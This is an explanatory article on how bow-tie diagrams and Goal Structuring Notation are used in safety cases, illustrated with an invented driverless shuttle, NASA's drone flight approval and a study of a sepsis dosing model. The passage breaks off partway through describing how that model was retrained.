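# Bow-tie analysis and Goal Structuring Notation in AI safety cases

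## What are a safety case, a bow-tie diagram and a GSN argument?

Bow-tie analysis and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) are two graphical methods from safety engineering. A bow-tie diagram shows what could cause a dangerous event, what harm could follow and which barriers could prevent the event or the harm. A GSN diagram sets out an argument, with a main claim at the top (usually that a system is acceptably safe), the smaller claims that support it below, and the evidence at the bottom. Early users of both methods worked in industries where one accident can kill many people. Both methods are used in safety cases. A safety case is the argument a company gives a regulator to show that its system is safe enough to operate. Engineers now also use both methods for systems that contain machine-learned parts.

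### The safety case

Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York, writes in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) that a safety case should communicate "a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument that a system is ..." in a particular context. He says "acceptably" because absolute safety is unattainable, so the argument has to show that the risk is within an agreed tolerable level. He specifies a context because almost anything is dangerous if people use it in the wrong way or the wrong place (his example is a house-brick). For instance, a safety case for a ferry in a harbour does not show that the same ferry is safe on the open sea.

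A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Other kinds of assurance case include security cases. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community interest company, defines an assurance case in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) as a reasoned argument, supported by a body of evidence, that something such as a system, service or organisation will work as intended for a stated use in a stated environment.

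People use "safety case" to mean both the argument and the report that contains it. Kelly points out that a company can have a report titled "Safety Case" but no safety case, because the report lacks a compelling argument. As a reviewer, he often saw companies submit hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables with little explanation of how they related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the reasoning. He holds that evidence needs an argument to explain it, and that an argument is unfounded without evidence.

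*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the practice of writing safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. It then spread in response to accidents. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) names three: the Windscale nuclear accident of the late 1950s, the Piper Alpha disaster on a North Sea oil and gas platform, and the Clapham rail crash in London. The companies involved knew about safety, and safety standards existed, but these were often prescriptive codes. A regulator specified how to build an installation, and the operator claimed it was safe because it complied. The designers and operators had not shown that they had thought systematically about how their own installation could go wrong.

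Regulators responded with safety-case regimes, in which the operator has to argue that its system is safe and the regulator judges the argument. The appeal is that a general code covers only what its writers foresaw, while the people who run a particular platform or railway know things about it that those writers did not. Habli and colleagues report that new systems in British defence, nuclear power and rail now need a safety case before approval. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) adds cars, aviation, medicine and oil and gas to the industries that use them.

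Kelly describes a typical safety case report as having sections on the system's scope, its hazards, the measures that reduce risk, the risk that remains after those measures, and the supporting tests and analyses. A bow-tie diagram shows the hazards and the measures, while GSN is a notation for drawing the argument that should connect every section to the conclusion.

### The bow-tie, with an invented shuttle

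The bow-tie diagram is named for its shape. Several causes on the left converge on one event in the middle, which branches out on the right into the harms that could follow. Much of the vocabulary below comes from *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook published jointly by the Energy Institute in London and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

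An invented example, simpler than any real design, helps to explain the parts. A driverless shuttle carries passengers round a university campus at up to 20 km/h. It has a forward-facing camera and a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled photographs to recognise people. The detector processes each camera image, and when it detects a person ahead, the shuttle brakes.

The *hazard* is a part of normal operation that can cause harm if someone loses control of it. For the shuttle, this is driving a heavy vehicle among pedestrians. The only way to remove that hazard is to stop running the shuttle.

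The *top event* is the moment control is lost, here when the shuttle is driving towards a pedestrian whom the detector has not reported. Nobody is hurt yet. If the top event included the injury, the right-hand side of the diagram would have no room for measures that could still prevent it.

*Threats* are the causes that can lead to the top event. In the example, daylight may fade until the detector starts to miss people in dark clothing, or mud may cover the camera lens. The *consequence*, on the far right, is that the shuttle strikes and injures the pedestrian.

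*Barriers* stand on the lines between these points:

- Between the fading light and the top event stands the light cut-out, which parks the shuttle as soon as a roof sensor reads less light than the engineers had when they tested the detector.
- Between the muddy lens and the top event stands the lens monitor, which parks the shuttle when a patch of the image stays the same while the vehicle moves.
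- Between the top event and the injury stands the lidar brake. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a fixed rule, with no learning in it, applies the brakes when any object comes too near.

The light cut-out and the lens monitor are prevention barriers. The lidar brake is a recovery barrier, which CCPS calls a mitigation barrier. In CCPS's glossary, a prevention barrier must be able to stop its threat completely and on its own, while a mitigation barrier need only reduce the harm. The lidar brake still counts as one if it sometimes only slows a collision from 20 km/h to walking pace. CCPS also requires every barrier to be effective, independent and auditable. These tests are hard to apply when a learned model is involved.

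A *control* is one of the specific measures that together make up a barrier, though CCPS also gives "control" as another name for the barrier itself. CCPS requires any active barrier to have parts that detect, decide and act. In the lidar brake, these are the scanner, the rule and the brakes, and the barrier doesn't work without all three.

A *degradation factor*, called an escalation factor in older diagrams, is a condition that weakens a barrier. For example, small knocks can push the lidar brake's laser scanner out of alignment. A weekly alignment check is a degradation control, and it goes on a side branch below the lidar brake because it cannot stop a shuttle by itself. CCPS warns that a bow-tie with too many barriers that do not belong on the main line can give its users a false sense of security.

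The same warning applies to barriers that share a weakness. The shuttle's three barriers appear as separate boxes in the diagram, but they all stop the vehicle with the same brakes, so one set of worn brake pads would defeat all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers had two older diagrams for this kind of reasoning, the fault tree and the event tree. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top, hence the term "top event", and traces it down through AND and OR gates to the basic failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an event and branches at each safety function according to whether the function works or fails. A fault tree turned on its side and joined to an event tree at the top event looks like a bow-tie.

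CCPS is careful to say that the likeness goes only so far. The logic gates are still there, but out of sight. Each threat needs its barrier to fail before it can do anything (an AND), and any one threat is enough for the top event (an OR). For the shuttle, write $T_1$ for fading light, $T_2$ for mud on the lens, and $B_1$, $B_2$ and $R$ for the statements that the light cut-out, the lens monitor and the lidar brake do their jobs. Then the top event $E$ and the injury $C$ are

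$$E = (T_1 \land \lnot B_1) \lor (T_2 \land \lnot B_2), \qquad C = E \land \lnot R.$$

A fault tree would show the first formula gate by gate. An event tree would cover the second and also include the branch where the lidar brake works and nobody is hurt. The bow-tie omits every branch that ends well. It also omits circumstances that are not barriers but still affect how bad the outcome is, such as wind direction and the timing of ignition in a gas release, or whether the pedestrian looks up and jumps clear of the shuttle. The formula for $C$ is therefore pessimistic.

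Fault trees and event trees can include probabilities, but the standard bow-tie is qualitative. CCPS considers this a strength because operators, managers and members of the public can read a bow-tie without training. A team first identifies hazards by other means, such as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which specialists work through a design looking for deviations nobody had thought of. The team then draws bow-ties for the hazards that warrant them.

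### Where the bow-tie came from

Nobody knows for certain who drew the first bow-tie diagram. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* traces the earliest known mention to 1979 course notes on hazard analysis from the British chemical company ICI, written for a lecture at the University of Queensland. It tentatively credits David Gill of ICI, and reports that people first called them "butterfly diagrams", which developed from the cause-consequence diagrams of the 1970s.

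Few companies used the bow-tie method before the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, concluded that the industry understood far too little about its hazards and their risks. According to Iddir's *Bow tie* (2015), Shell then developed the technique in the early 1990s to improve safety on such platforms. CCPS credits Shell as the first major company to build it fully into its business. *Bow-Tie Diagram*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page for defence engineers, says the method originated in oil and gas safety cases. The ICI notes cast doubt on that origin, but the bow-tie does seem to have become a working tool there.

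### Goal Structuring Notation

A GSN diagram, or goal structure, consists of boxes of different shapes and two kinds of arrow. The table lists the elements, with examples from a possible argument about the shuttle's lidar brake.

| Element | Symbol | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The lidar brake stops the shuttle short of any pedestrian in its path |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning from sub-goals to the goal above them | Argue in turn over detecting, deciding and braking |
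| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Report on track trials with dummies |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | The scope of a claim, or a definition | Campus loop, up to 20 km/h |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The test track gives the same grip as the campus road |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The author's reason for choosing a claim or strategy | The split follows the order in which the brake acts |
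| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond below | A claim that the author has left without an argument | The scanner stays aligned between weekly checks |
| Module | Box with a small tab on top | A self-contained part of the argument | Argument for the mechanical brakes |

Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and connect goals to strategies, sub-goals and solutions. Arrows with hollow heads mean "in context of" and connect a goal or strategy to its contexts, assumptions and justifications. SCSC forbids loops, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly.

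An author who draws solid arrows from a goal to two sub-goals asserts that the sub-goals, if both true, are sufficient to establish the goal. Most of the risk in a GSN argument comes from this step, because each sub-goal can be true and well supported while the set as a whole misses something. A strategy describes the step in words, and the problem is often in its assumptions. The standard gives the example of a strategy to argue that the developers have eliminated all hazards, on the assumption that they have identified all credible ones. Assumptions and contexts apply to the element they are attached to and everything beneath it, while a justification applies only to that element.

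Kelly illustrates the notation with the control system of an industrial press. The top goal is that the control logic is free of faults. Kelly supports it by arguing that the logic meets every safety requirement and that each identified software hazard is absent. These two strategies lead to five sub-goals. One is that the press can close unintentionally after its point of no return only if a component fails. The evidence for this sub-goal is a fault-tree analysis and the results of tests aimed at that hazard.

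In 2000 the defence companies QinetiQ and BAE Systems asked York to extend GSN for aircraft electronics in which many functions share the same computers. To certify such systems at reasonable cost, they needed separate pieces of argument, called modules, that could be combined. An author who needs a claim from another module repeats it as an "away goal", with a label showing where to find its support.

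Kelly developed GSN into its mature form, but the work began before he joined it. *The Goal Structuring Notation*, the University of York's history of the method, starts with two research projects called ASAM ("A Safety Argument Manager"), which were under way in the early 1990s. The researchers first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of how people back up claims in ordinary reasoning directly to industrial safety cases. Their industrial partners needed to show an argument at several levels of detail, so the group combined Toulmin's ideas with goal hierarchies from software requirements engineering. Kelly arrived as a research student in 1994. Early users such as Rolls-Royce got promising but inconsistent results because nobody had yet defined the symbols precisely. Kelly defined them in a method he published in 1998.

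A group of users from industry and universities turned GSN into a community standard in 2011. The third version, from May 2021, developed the notation for modules and added ways to attach arguments about confidence and to record counter-arguments. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* calls GSN the most commonly used notation for safety arguments. The main alternative, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, comes from the London consultancy Adelard and also builds on Toulmin's work.

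### Two meanings of "hazard"

The word "hazard" has two senses in bow-ties and GSN arguments. CCPS's glossary defines it as an operation, activity or material with the potential to cause harm, which is present during normal work. Other safety engineers use it for the dangerous event at the centre of a bow-tie, called the top event. SCSC gives "Fault Tree for Hazard H1" as a sample GSN solution, and since a fault tree starts from an unwanted event, H1 must be a top event. Similarly, in the UK Ministry of Defence's example of a ship's magazine, the "hazard" is a fire or explosion.

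Usage in health care is even looser. The Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis*, a guide for the National Health Service, describes hazards as "what can go wrong" and puts them on the left of the diagram. Hazards in this sense are close to what CCPS calls threats.

The claim "We have eliminated the hazard" means different things under the two senses of "hazard". In CCPS's sense, it means that the shuttle no longer runs among pedestrians, which a company might achieve within days. In the other sense, it means that the shuttle still runs among pedestrians but never drives towards one whom the detector has missed, which is a very strong claim about a neural network.

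### What each notation leaves out

An engineer who draws the lidar brake in a bow-tie asserts that it will work, but the standard diagram has no place for the reasons. Bow-tie software often lets users record each barrier's owner, status and effectiveness rating, but a rating of "good" is another assertion. The UK Ministry of Defence lists as one of the method's disadvantages that it offers no framework for judging whether the chosen safeguards are sufficient. Two companies could draw the same bow-tie for the same shuttle even if one had run a thousand track trials and the other had run none.

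The purpose of GSN is to show the reasons for a claim. SCSC states that writing an argument in the notation does nothing to establish its truth; the benefit is that a reader can see the author's basis for the claim and challenge it. A goal structure can be complete and correct without showing the order of events, because an arrow in GSN means that one thing *supports* another, whereas a line in a bow-tie means that one thing can *lead to* another.

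The lidar argument in the table shows the gap. It cites a report on track trials, which a reader can request and criticise. But the author can follow the notation without showing that the lidar brake acts only after the detector has missed someone, or that there is no further barrier behind it. The author may have put this information in a fault tree and cited the tree as a solution, but then it sits in an appendix. A reviewer who finds that the trials took place only in dry weather will know which claim is in doubt, but not that the lidar brake was the last barrier protecting the pedestrian from the shuttle.

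## How is a bow-tie diagram turned into a GSN argument?

Safety arguments described barriers long before anyone had a rule for building an argument from them. For example, an author might write in the middle of a paragraph that an operator will notice a wrong reading and correct it, without marking this as a barrier. Smith, Harrison and Schupp (2004) argued in *How Explicit Are the Barriers to Failure in Safety Arguments?* that a certifier's confidence in a system comes from analysing its barriers, yet safety cases document those barriers only implicitly.

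They wanted analysts to name each barrier during the hazard analysis so that they could reconsider particular design choices. Later, someone could check that each barrier exists in the running system and compare its performance with the analysts' predictions. The paper covers only the first stage, matching analysts' reasons for thinking a hazard is under control with the idea of a barrier. Its two examples are software that helps radiologists read mammograms and a European plan to let aircraft choose their own routes. In related work, Schupp, Smith and colleagues borrowed a barrier-based design technique from chemical engineering to deal with human factors.

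Smith and colleagues started from the argument and looked for the barriers in it. Twenty years later, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, by Denney and Pai (2024), two computer scientists at NASA's Ames Research Center, starts from the barriers and gives a rule for structuring the argument.

### From the consequences back to the threats

Because bow-tie lines show causes and GSN arrows show support, the rule begins on the right of the bow-tie, which becomes the top of the argument, and works leftwards:

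1. Take each consequence and claim that it is "acceptably mitigated", meaning that its residual risk meets a target. In aviation this is the target level of safety, a maximum acceptable probability of the harm for each flight hour or other unit of use.
2. Support that claim with the claim that every identified cause of the consequence is acceptably mitigated.
3. Support the claim about the causes with two more: the barriers that apply to them are operational and effective, and each cause has the probability that the analysts stated for it.
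4. Treat each cause as the consequence of whatever lies to its left, and repeat. Stop at the threats, and cite evidence there that each one has its stated probability.

Both claims in the third step are necessary. A barrier that fails once in a hundred uses may be good enough if the shuttle needs it once in ten years, but not if the shuttle needs it on every trip. "Operational" and "effective" are also separate requirements, at least in their ordinary senses. An unplugged lidar brake is not operational, and one that reacts too slowly is not effective.

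The finished argument is that the risk of each consequence is acceptable if the barriers work and the events are as rare as the analysts assumed.

### The shuttle's argument

Denney and Pai give the rule in a few sentences, without a worked diagram, so the table below is one reading of it. The table uses the campus shuttle example, where the top event is the shuttle driving towards a pedestrian the detector has not reported.

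| Goal | Claim | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The shuttle strikes and injures a pedestrian no more often than the target allows | G2 |
| G2 | The top event leads to such an injury no more often than the target allows | G3, G4 |
| G3 | The lidar brake is operational and effective | Nothing yet |
| G4 | The top event happens no more often than stated | G5, G8 |
| G5 | Fading light leads to the top event no more often than stated | G6, G7 |
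| G6 | The light cut-out is operational and effective | Nothing yet |
| G7 | Daylight fades below the tested level no more often than stated | Solution: a year of roof-sensor readings |
| G8 | Mud on the lens leads to the top event no more often than stated | G9, G10 |
| G9 | The lens monitor is operational and effective | Nothing yet |
| G10 | Mud covers the lens no more often than stated | Solution: lens inspection log |

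G2 looks redundant because the injury has only one cause in this bow-tie. If a brake failure could also cause the injury, the argument would have a second goal beside G2.

The argument depends on three claims about barriers (G3, G6 and G9) and two about how often the threats arise (G7 and G10). The other five goals only connect these claims. Denney and Pai specify evidence for the threats, but their rule does not specify what evidence should support a barrier, so G3, G6 and G9 would be undeveloped goals in GSN.

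One way to develop the claims about barriers is to apply the same method to each barrier. In Denney and Pai's model, a barrier is itself a system and can have its own events and barriers. For the lidar brake, a knock that moves the laser scanner would be a threat, and the weekly alignment check would be a barrier against it. The argument can then include the degradation factors shown on the side branches of a bow-tie.

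A reviewer who finds that the lidar trials took place only in dry weather has reason to doubt G3. With the two notations joined, the reviewer can also see that G3 sits directly below the claim about injury with no second barrier next to it, so nothing else protects the pedestrian once the top event has happened.

### Keeping the argument and the measurements consistent

Denney and Pai wrote the rule to connect a safety case to measurements of the system in use. Their own example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway with the help of a neural network. They attach *indicators* to the claims. An indicator consists of a quantity to measure, a threshold for it and an amount of use over which to measure it. For G3, an indicator might be that the lidar brake fails at most once in 1,000 emergency stops. The indicators, the measurements behind them and the links to the safety case together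 form what they call a safety measurement basis.

The indicators and the argument can come apart. A company might count lidar failures without any claim that depends on the count, or claim a failure rate that nobody measures. To rule this out, Denney and Pai define two operations. The operation $F$ takes an argument and extracts its indicators. The operation $G$ takes a set of indicators and builds a skeleton argument around them, in the shape that the rule prescribes. They then require

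$$G;F = I, \qquad F;G \le I,$$

where the semicolon means "do the left one first" and $I$ means "leave everything as it was".

The equation on the left means that if engineers build a skeleton argument from a set of indicators and then extract the indicators from it, they must get the same set back. If the lidar indicator were in the original set but not in the extracted one, the argument would have no proper place for it.

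The condition on the right starts from a finished argument. Engineers extract its indicators and build a new skeleton from them. The skeleton will usually contain less than the original, which the condition allows as long as the original contains everything in the skeleton. For instance, the shuttle's argument might explain why trials with dummies are a fair test of how the brake responds to real pedestrians. No indicator captures that explanation, so it is lost when engineers apply $F$ and $G$, but the original argument may still contain it.

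Both conditions only compare the argument with the measurements, so they can be met even when both omit a real hazard. If nobody thought of low sun dazzling the camera, there would be no goal about it and no indicator for it, and the argument and measurements would still agree. Denney and Pai also present the conditions as an outline and for now exclude changes to the barriers themselves, such as the company replacing the lidar with radar. The prototype they describe can trace an indicator to the goals and barriers it concerns, but they do not list an automatic check of either condition among its functions.

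### One model behind many bow-ties

The shuttle has one bow-tie, but a real system usually has many, and they overlap. NASA engineers faced this problem when they wanted to fly a fleet of small drones beyond their pilots' sight to test a traffic-management system for low-flying drones. US rules mostly kept small drones within sight of their pilots, so NASA had to submit a safety case to get approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

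*Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (Clothier, Denney and Pai) describes the site as a block of airspace up to 700 feet above a sparsely populated part of California's Central Valley. Several small airports were nearby, and farm aircraft were known to fly through the block at low altitude. Some local aircraft might not have a working transponder, the radio device that reports an aircraft's position, and air traffic control could not see such aircraft on radar at low altitude.

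Denney, Pai and Whiteside (2017), in *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, show shortened versions of three of the bow-ties:

- The first has as its top event that a drone and a crewed aircraft lose safe separation. One of the threats is that a crewed aircraft intrudes into the drones' airspace, and the consequence is a mid-air collision.
- The second is for the same hazard, but its top event is the intrusion. Loss of safe separation is now one of the consequences.
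- The third also has the intrusion as its top event, but for a different hazard. Here the danger comes from aircraft circling to land at an airfield outside the block, which could turn towards the drones and leave little time to react.

The first two diagrams both show the path from the intrusion to the loss of separation, with the same barriers along it: avoidance manoeuvres, an independent way to abort the flight, and emergency procedures.

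Engineers usually draw each bow-tie separately, so shared parts can easily become inconsistent. In an early version of the third diagram, notifying air traffic control and broadcasting a radio warning to local pilots belonged to separate barriers. The team later combined them into one barrier, the emergency procedures. If someone made that change in one diagram but not in another, the two would show different numbers of barriers protecting the same aircraft. The crew's written procedures describe the same actions, so they could also stop matching the diagrams.

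Separate diagrams can also understate the risk. The intrusion appears under two hazards, each with its own threats. Denney and colleagues point out that a calculation from a single bow-tie therefore counts only part of the total risk of an intrusion.

Their solution is a *safety architecture*. It has one list of all the events, barriers and controls, and a network for each hazard that shows which events can lead to others and what stands between them. A bow-tie is a view of this network. An engineer picks a top event, and the view extends to the nearest events on either side. This choice alone determines whether the intrusion appears as a threat, a top event or a consequence. Editing a barrier in one view changes it in the model and so in every other view.

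Denney and Pai's rule applies to the whole safety architecture. If it were applied to each bow-tie separately, a barrier that appears in two bow-ties would get two separate claims, and the argument's author could support one and forget the other.

### The AdvoCATE tool

The team built safety architectures into AdvoCATE (Assurance Case Automation Toolset). Denney and Pai's *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2018) says they developed it because existing tools offered little or no automation for common tasks, such as filling in a standard argument pattern or splitting a large argument into modules. According to NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), an assurance case in AdvoCATE combines GSN arguments with a safety architecture, a hazard analysis and a model of the evidence. The sepsis model study in the next section also used AdvoCATE.

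AdvoCATE automatically warns the user about some mistakes in a safety architecture, such as having no barrier between two events. Denney and colleagues give an example in which they split the loss of safe separation into two events, with aircraft first coming closer than they should and then nearly colliding. This left no barrier between the two events, and the tool marked the gap. It also warns when the same control appears twice on one path, and when a breach of some controls would make later controls from the same barrier useless.

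The check for repeated controls could catch the shuttle's shared brakes only if the engineers had listed the brakes as a control under both the lens monitor and the lidar brake. The tool would then find the repetition on the path from the muddy lens to the injury. If they had entered each barrier as a single box, the tool would miss the shared brakes, because it only compares entries in the model and the two boxes would have different names.

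The tool can also produce views for particular readers. One lists all the threats that a chosen barrier must address. Another lists the barriers each crew member is responsible for, which helps when writing checklists.

### What the regulator approved

The safety case NASA gave the FAA for the drone flights used bow-ties for the main risk assessments rather than one large GSN argument. Denney and colleagues say that its structured arguments covered the systems for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. Clothier and colleagues explain that these arguments were for the critical barriers, where the regulator wanted more assurance that the equipment was fit for purpose.

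This division fits what the regulators asked about. Denney and colleagues recall that the regulators wanted an overall picture of the barriers and how much they would reduce the risk, and went into detail only for some barriers, such as the radar. A simplified view that showed the barriers without their controls was especially useful in these discussions.

The FAA approved the flights. Denney and colleagues knew of no one else in the US who had received approval to fly several small drones beyond sight, over sparsely populated land, in airspace open to other aircraft. They call their views and risk analysis "instrumental" in the approval, but they built the case themselves and do not quote the FAA's reasons. *Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach*, a talk by the same NASA group, reports that the regulator and NASA's own safety boards reviewed several of the group's drone safety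 cases, and that some led to approved flights.

So at least one demanding regulator has accepted a safety case that combined bow-ties with structured arguments, which is good evidence that the combination can work in practice. It is much weaker evidence for the translation rule, since NASA wrote arguments only for selected barriers and published the rule years later. It also provides no evidence about machine learning, because the operation's safety did not depend on showing that a learned model works. The barriers in the published bow-ties include radar, human observers, emergency procedures and a way to abort the flight.

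Clothier and colleagues defend the selective approach. They accept that one argument could cover the whole system, but found it more useful to write arguments where assurance was most needed, for example where a threat has only one barrier. They think reliability data may be more useful than an argument when there is plenty of it for a barrier. On this view, an author could use the translation rule to list all the claims, then decide which to argue in detail.

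### What a person has to add

The rule generates claims about each event, barrier and threat probability already in the bow-tie. Clothier and colleagues propose a fuller structure with five levels: the whole system, a single kind of harm, one chain of events, one barrier and one control. The upper levels follow the bow-tie much as the rule does, but each level also includes properties that are not in the diagram and need their own arguments.

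Even the claim that a barrier is "effective" depends on someone specifying what the barrier must do. In the drone argument, the surveillance barrier has to detect and track aircraft with and without working transponders, and warn the crew early enough. The avoidance manoeuvres then have to separate the drones from the intruder. These claims are broken down into requirements, and evidence is sought for each one. For G3, an engineer would have to write something like "the lidar brake stops the shuttle from 20 km/h before it reaches any object taller than 50 cm, on wet or dry tarmac". Choosing 50 cm is a safety decision, because the requirement then doesn't cover a child who has fallen over.

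*Completeness* is harder to show. The rule requires an argument about all the *identified* causes, so it cannot show that the team identified them all. If the team forgets a threat, the argument has one goal fewer and no visible gap. Clothier and colleagues call completeness coverage, and say the case should cover all hazards and consequences, and all the ways each consequence could come about. An author could add a goal stating that the team has found every credible threat to the shuttle, and support it with a record of the hazard study, the participants' qualifications and reports of accidents to similar vehicles. This would be evidence of a careful search, but not proof that nothing is missing.

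*Independence* matters because of how the probabilities combine. Take some invented figures. Daylight fades too far on one trip in 100, and the light cut-out and the lidar brake each fail once in 100 calls. Assume also that there is always a pedestrian in the way. If the two barriers fail independently, fading light leads to an injury on

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

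of trips. Now suppose that one of the reasons for failure is worn brake pads, which defeat both barriers on one trip in 1,000. Each barrier can still have a failure rate of one in 100, so G3 and G6 remain true. But the pads alone now produce an injury on one trip in 100,000, ten times the previous total. Every barrier passes its own test and the conclusion is still wrong.

Clothier and colleagues argue that the surveillance and avoidance barriers are independent when a mid-air collision threatens. They support this claim in four ways, which include showing that the team has dealt with shared causes of failure, that the two barriers are built differently and that they use different data. A similar argument for the shuttle would fail at the first of these, because the light cut-out and the lidar brake rely on the same braking system. Finding this would be useful, because the company could then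 fit a second braking system or stop treating the two as full barriers.

Barriers can also interfere with one another or create new dangers. The light cut-out might stop the shuttle just beyond a bend, where a cyclist could ride into it. *Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach* calls for separate assurance that each layer of protection is effective, that the combination is effective and that the team has managed the interactions between subsystems. The translation rule produces the claims about the layers, but someone who knows the campus has to identify dangers such as the collision with the cyclist.

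The argument must also justify the target in G1, a choice that Denney and Pai leave outside the scope of their paper. Clothier and colleagues add that meeting a target may not be enough, because some regulators also require a company to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under such a rule, a company could meet every goal in the table and still have to explain why it had not fitted a cheap rear-facing scanner.

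Last, a person has to argue that the *evidence* deserves trust. A solution at the bottom of the generated argument is an assertion that a threat has its stated probability. Denney and Pai describe this probability as "assumed". When they use test results to estimate how well a barrier will perform, they assume that the tests represent real operation and leave this to be shown in the safety case. Clothier and colleagues list input data quality, staff competence and tool qualification as matters that may need assurance, but do not work out the arguments for them. In the shuttle's diagram, the evidence for G10 is a circle labelled "lens inspection log". A reader has to open the log to find out whether it covers a wet winter or only one dry summer.

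## What does the method look like when applied to a real machine-learning model?

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a neural network that recommends drug doses for sepsis, whereas NASA's drone flights did not depend on a learned model. They took a published model, looked for ways it could harm a patient, retrained it, and built a safety argument with bow-ties and GSN. Jia's doctoral thesis at York, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), gives a longer account with more test results and a revised argument.

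### The model and its place on the ward

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, and in severe cases they add intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The best doses of these two treatments remain uncertain, so researchers have tried to find better ones by applying reinforcement learning to hospital records. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm looks for the choices that earn the most reward over time.

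Jia and colleagues adapted a model that Raghu and colleagues published in 2017. For each four-hour step, the model takes in 47 features of a patient, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and recommends one of 25 treatments (five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor). In training, the model received 15 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 15 if the patient had died, with smaller amounts during treatment for changes in organ function and blood lactate. Training produces a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing treatments. The patient records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays, and the doses that doctors gave in those records are the "clinician policy" used for comparison.

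In the planned workflow, a doctor first decides on doses, then sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drugs. Most advisory systems show their advice first, but having the doctor decide first would let a later trial count how often the advice turns a right decision into a wrong one. The authors add that hospitals could drop the doctor's first step once they trust the model. Someone would then have to revisit the safety case, because the doctor would no longer have an independent decision to compare with the model's.

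### Nineteen causes of one top event

Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers carried out the hazard analysis. They used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a version of HAZOP for software. Analysts apply guidewords to each step of a process: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. For vasopressors, the team identified six hazards: the patient might get no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a late dose, or a dose that differs sharply from the one before. They skipped "early" because researchers are still studying whether earlier vasopressors help.

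The study examines the sudden dose change in detail. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so a change takes effect quickly. A sharp drop in dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure, kidney failure or a heart attack, and a sharp rise can cause an irregular heartbeat or a stroke. Jia and colleagues call the sudden change a "hazard", but in CCPS's terms it is the top event, and the hazard is giving vasopressors at all.

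The team then worked backwards from the nurse's action to the model's inputs, and asked at each step what could lead to the sudden change. They found 19 causes:

| Causes | Where they arise | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Giving the drug | Kinked line; failed pump; nurse prepares the wrong dose |
| 7–9 | The doctor's final decision | Doctor fails to check the current dose; doctor accepts a sharp change that the model recommends |
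| 10–14 | Building the model | Features leave out something important; unsuitable reward, cost function, settings or training data |
| 15–19 | Data entering the model | Another patient's results; a value in the wrong unit |

Causes 1 to 8 could occur in a hospital that doesn't use the model. Cause 9 requires two failures, because the model has to recommend a sharp change and the doctor has to accept it. The doctor might accept it because of automation bias, the habit of relying on a computer's output instead of checking it. The analysis sets aside cause 8, in which the doctor's own initial recommendation contains the sharp change.

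### From causes to requirements

Jia and colleagues wrote their safety requirements for the point where the model's advice reaches the doctor. The failure there is a recommendation to change the dose sharply. Requirement R0 addresses this failure directly, and R1 to R5 address the five causes that arise in building the model.

| Requirement | What it demands | Cause | First attempt to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
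| R0 | Sudden changes in recommended dose are close to clinician practice | – | Test after training |
| R1 | The features are sufficient to control sudden changes | 10 | 47 features |
| R2 | The reward function is appropriate for recognising a good outcome | 11 | Survival, organ function and lactate |
| R3 | The cost function is appropriate for penalising hazardous behaviour | 12 | A standard function with one extra term |
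| R4 | Engineers optimise the model's settings on validation data | 13 | Manual tuning on 2,149 patients |
| R5 | The patients meet recognised criteria for sepsis | 14 | The Sepsis-3 definition |

The cost function in R3 is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible.

An outsider can check R4 and R5, but it is much harder to check whether features are "sufficient" or a reward function "appropriate", since almost any sensible design could qualify. The authors judged that their first design satisfied R1 to R5. They noted that they still had to test the trained model against R0, even though satisfying the other requirements might seem to establish it. The model failed R0 by a wide margin, so satisfying R1 to R5 had not been enough to ensure R0.

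### The test on 2,160 patients

The test used the records of 2,160 patients whose data had not been used to train the algorithm. For each patient, the researchers found the largest change in vasopressor dose between consecutive four-hour steps and counted it as dangerous if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min). Doctors usually consider a norepinephrine dose above 0.5 mcg/kg/min high and rarely go above 1.0.

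| Policy | Patients with a jump above 0.75 | Share of patients | Estimated policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 | 35% | 10.9 |
| Retrained model | 170 | 8% | 8.07 |

After the original model's poor result, the authors made two changes. They added a feature to the model's input, the change in dose relative to the previous step, so that training could take account of a jump. They also added a penalty to the cost function, which became

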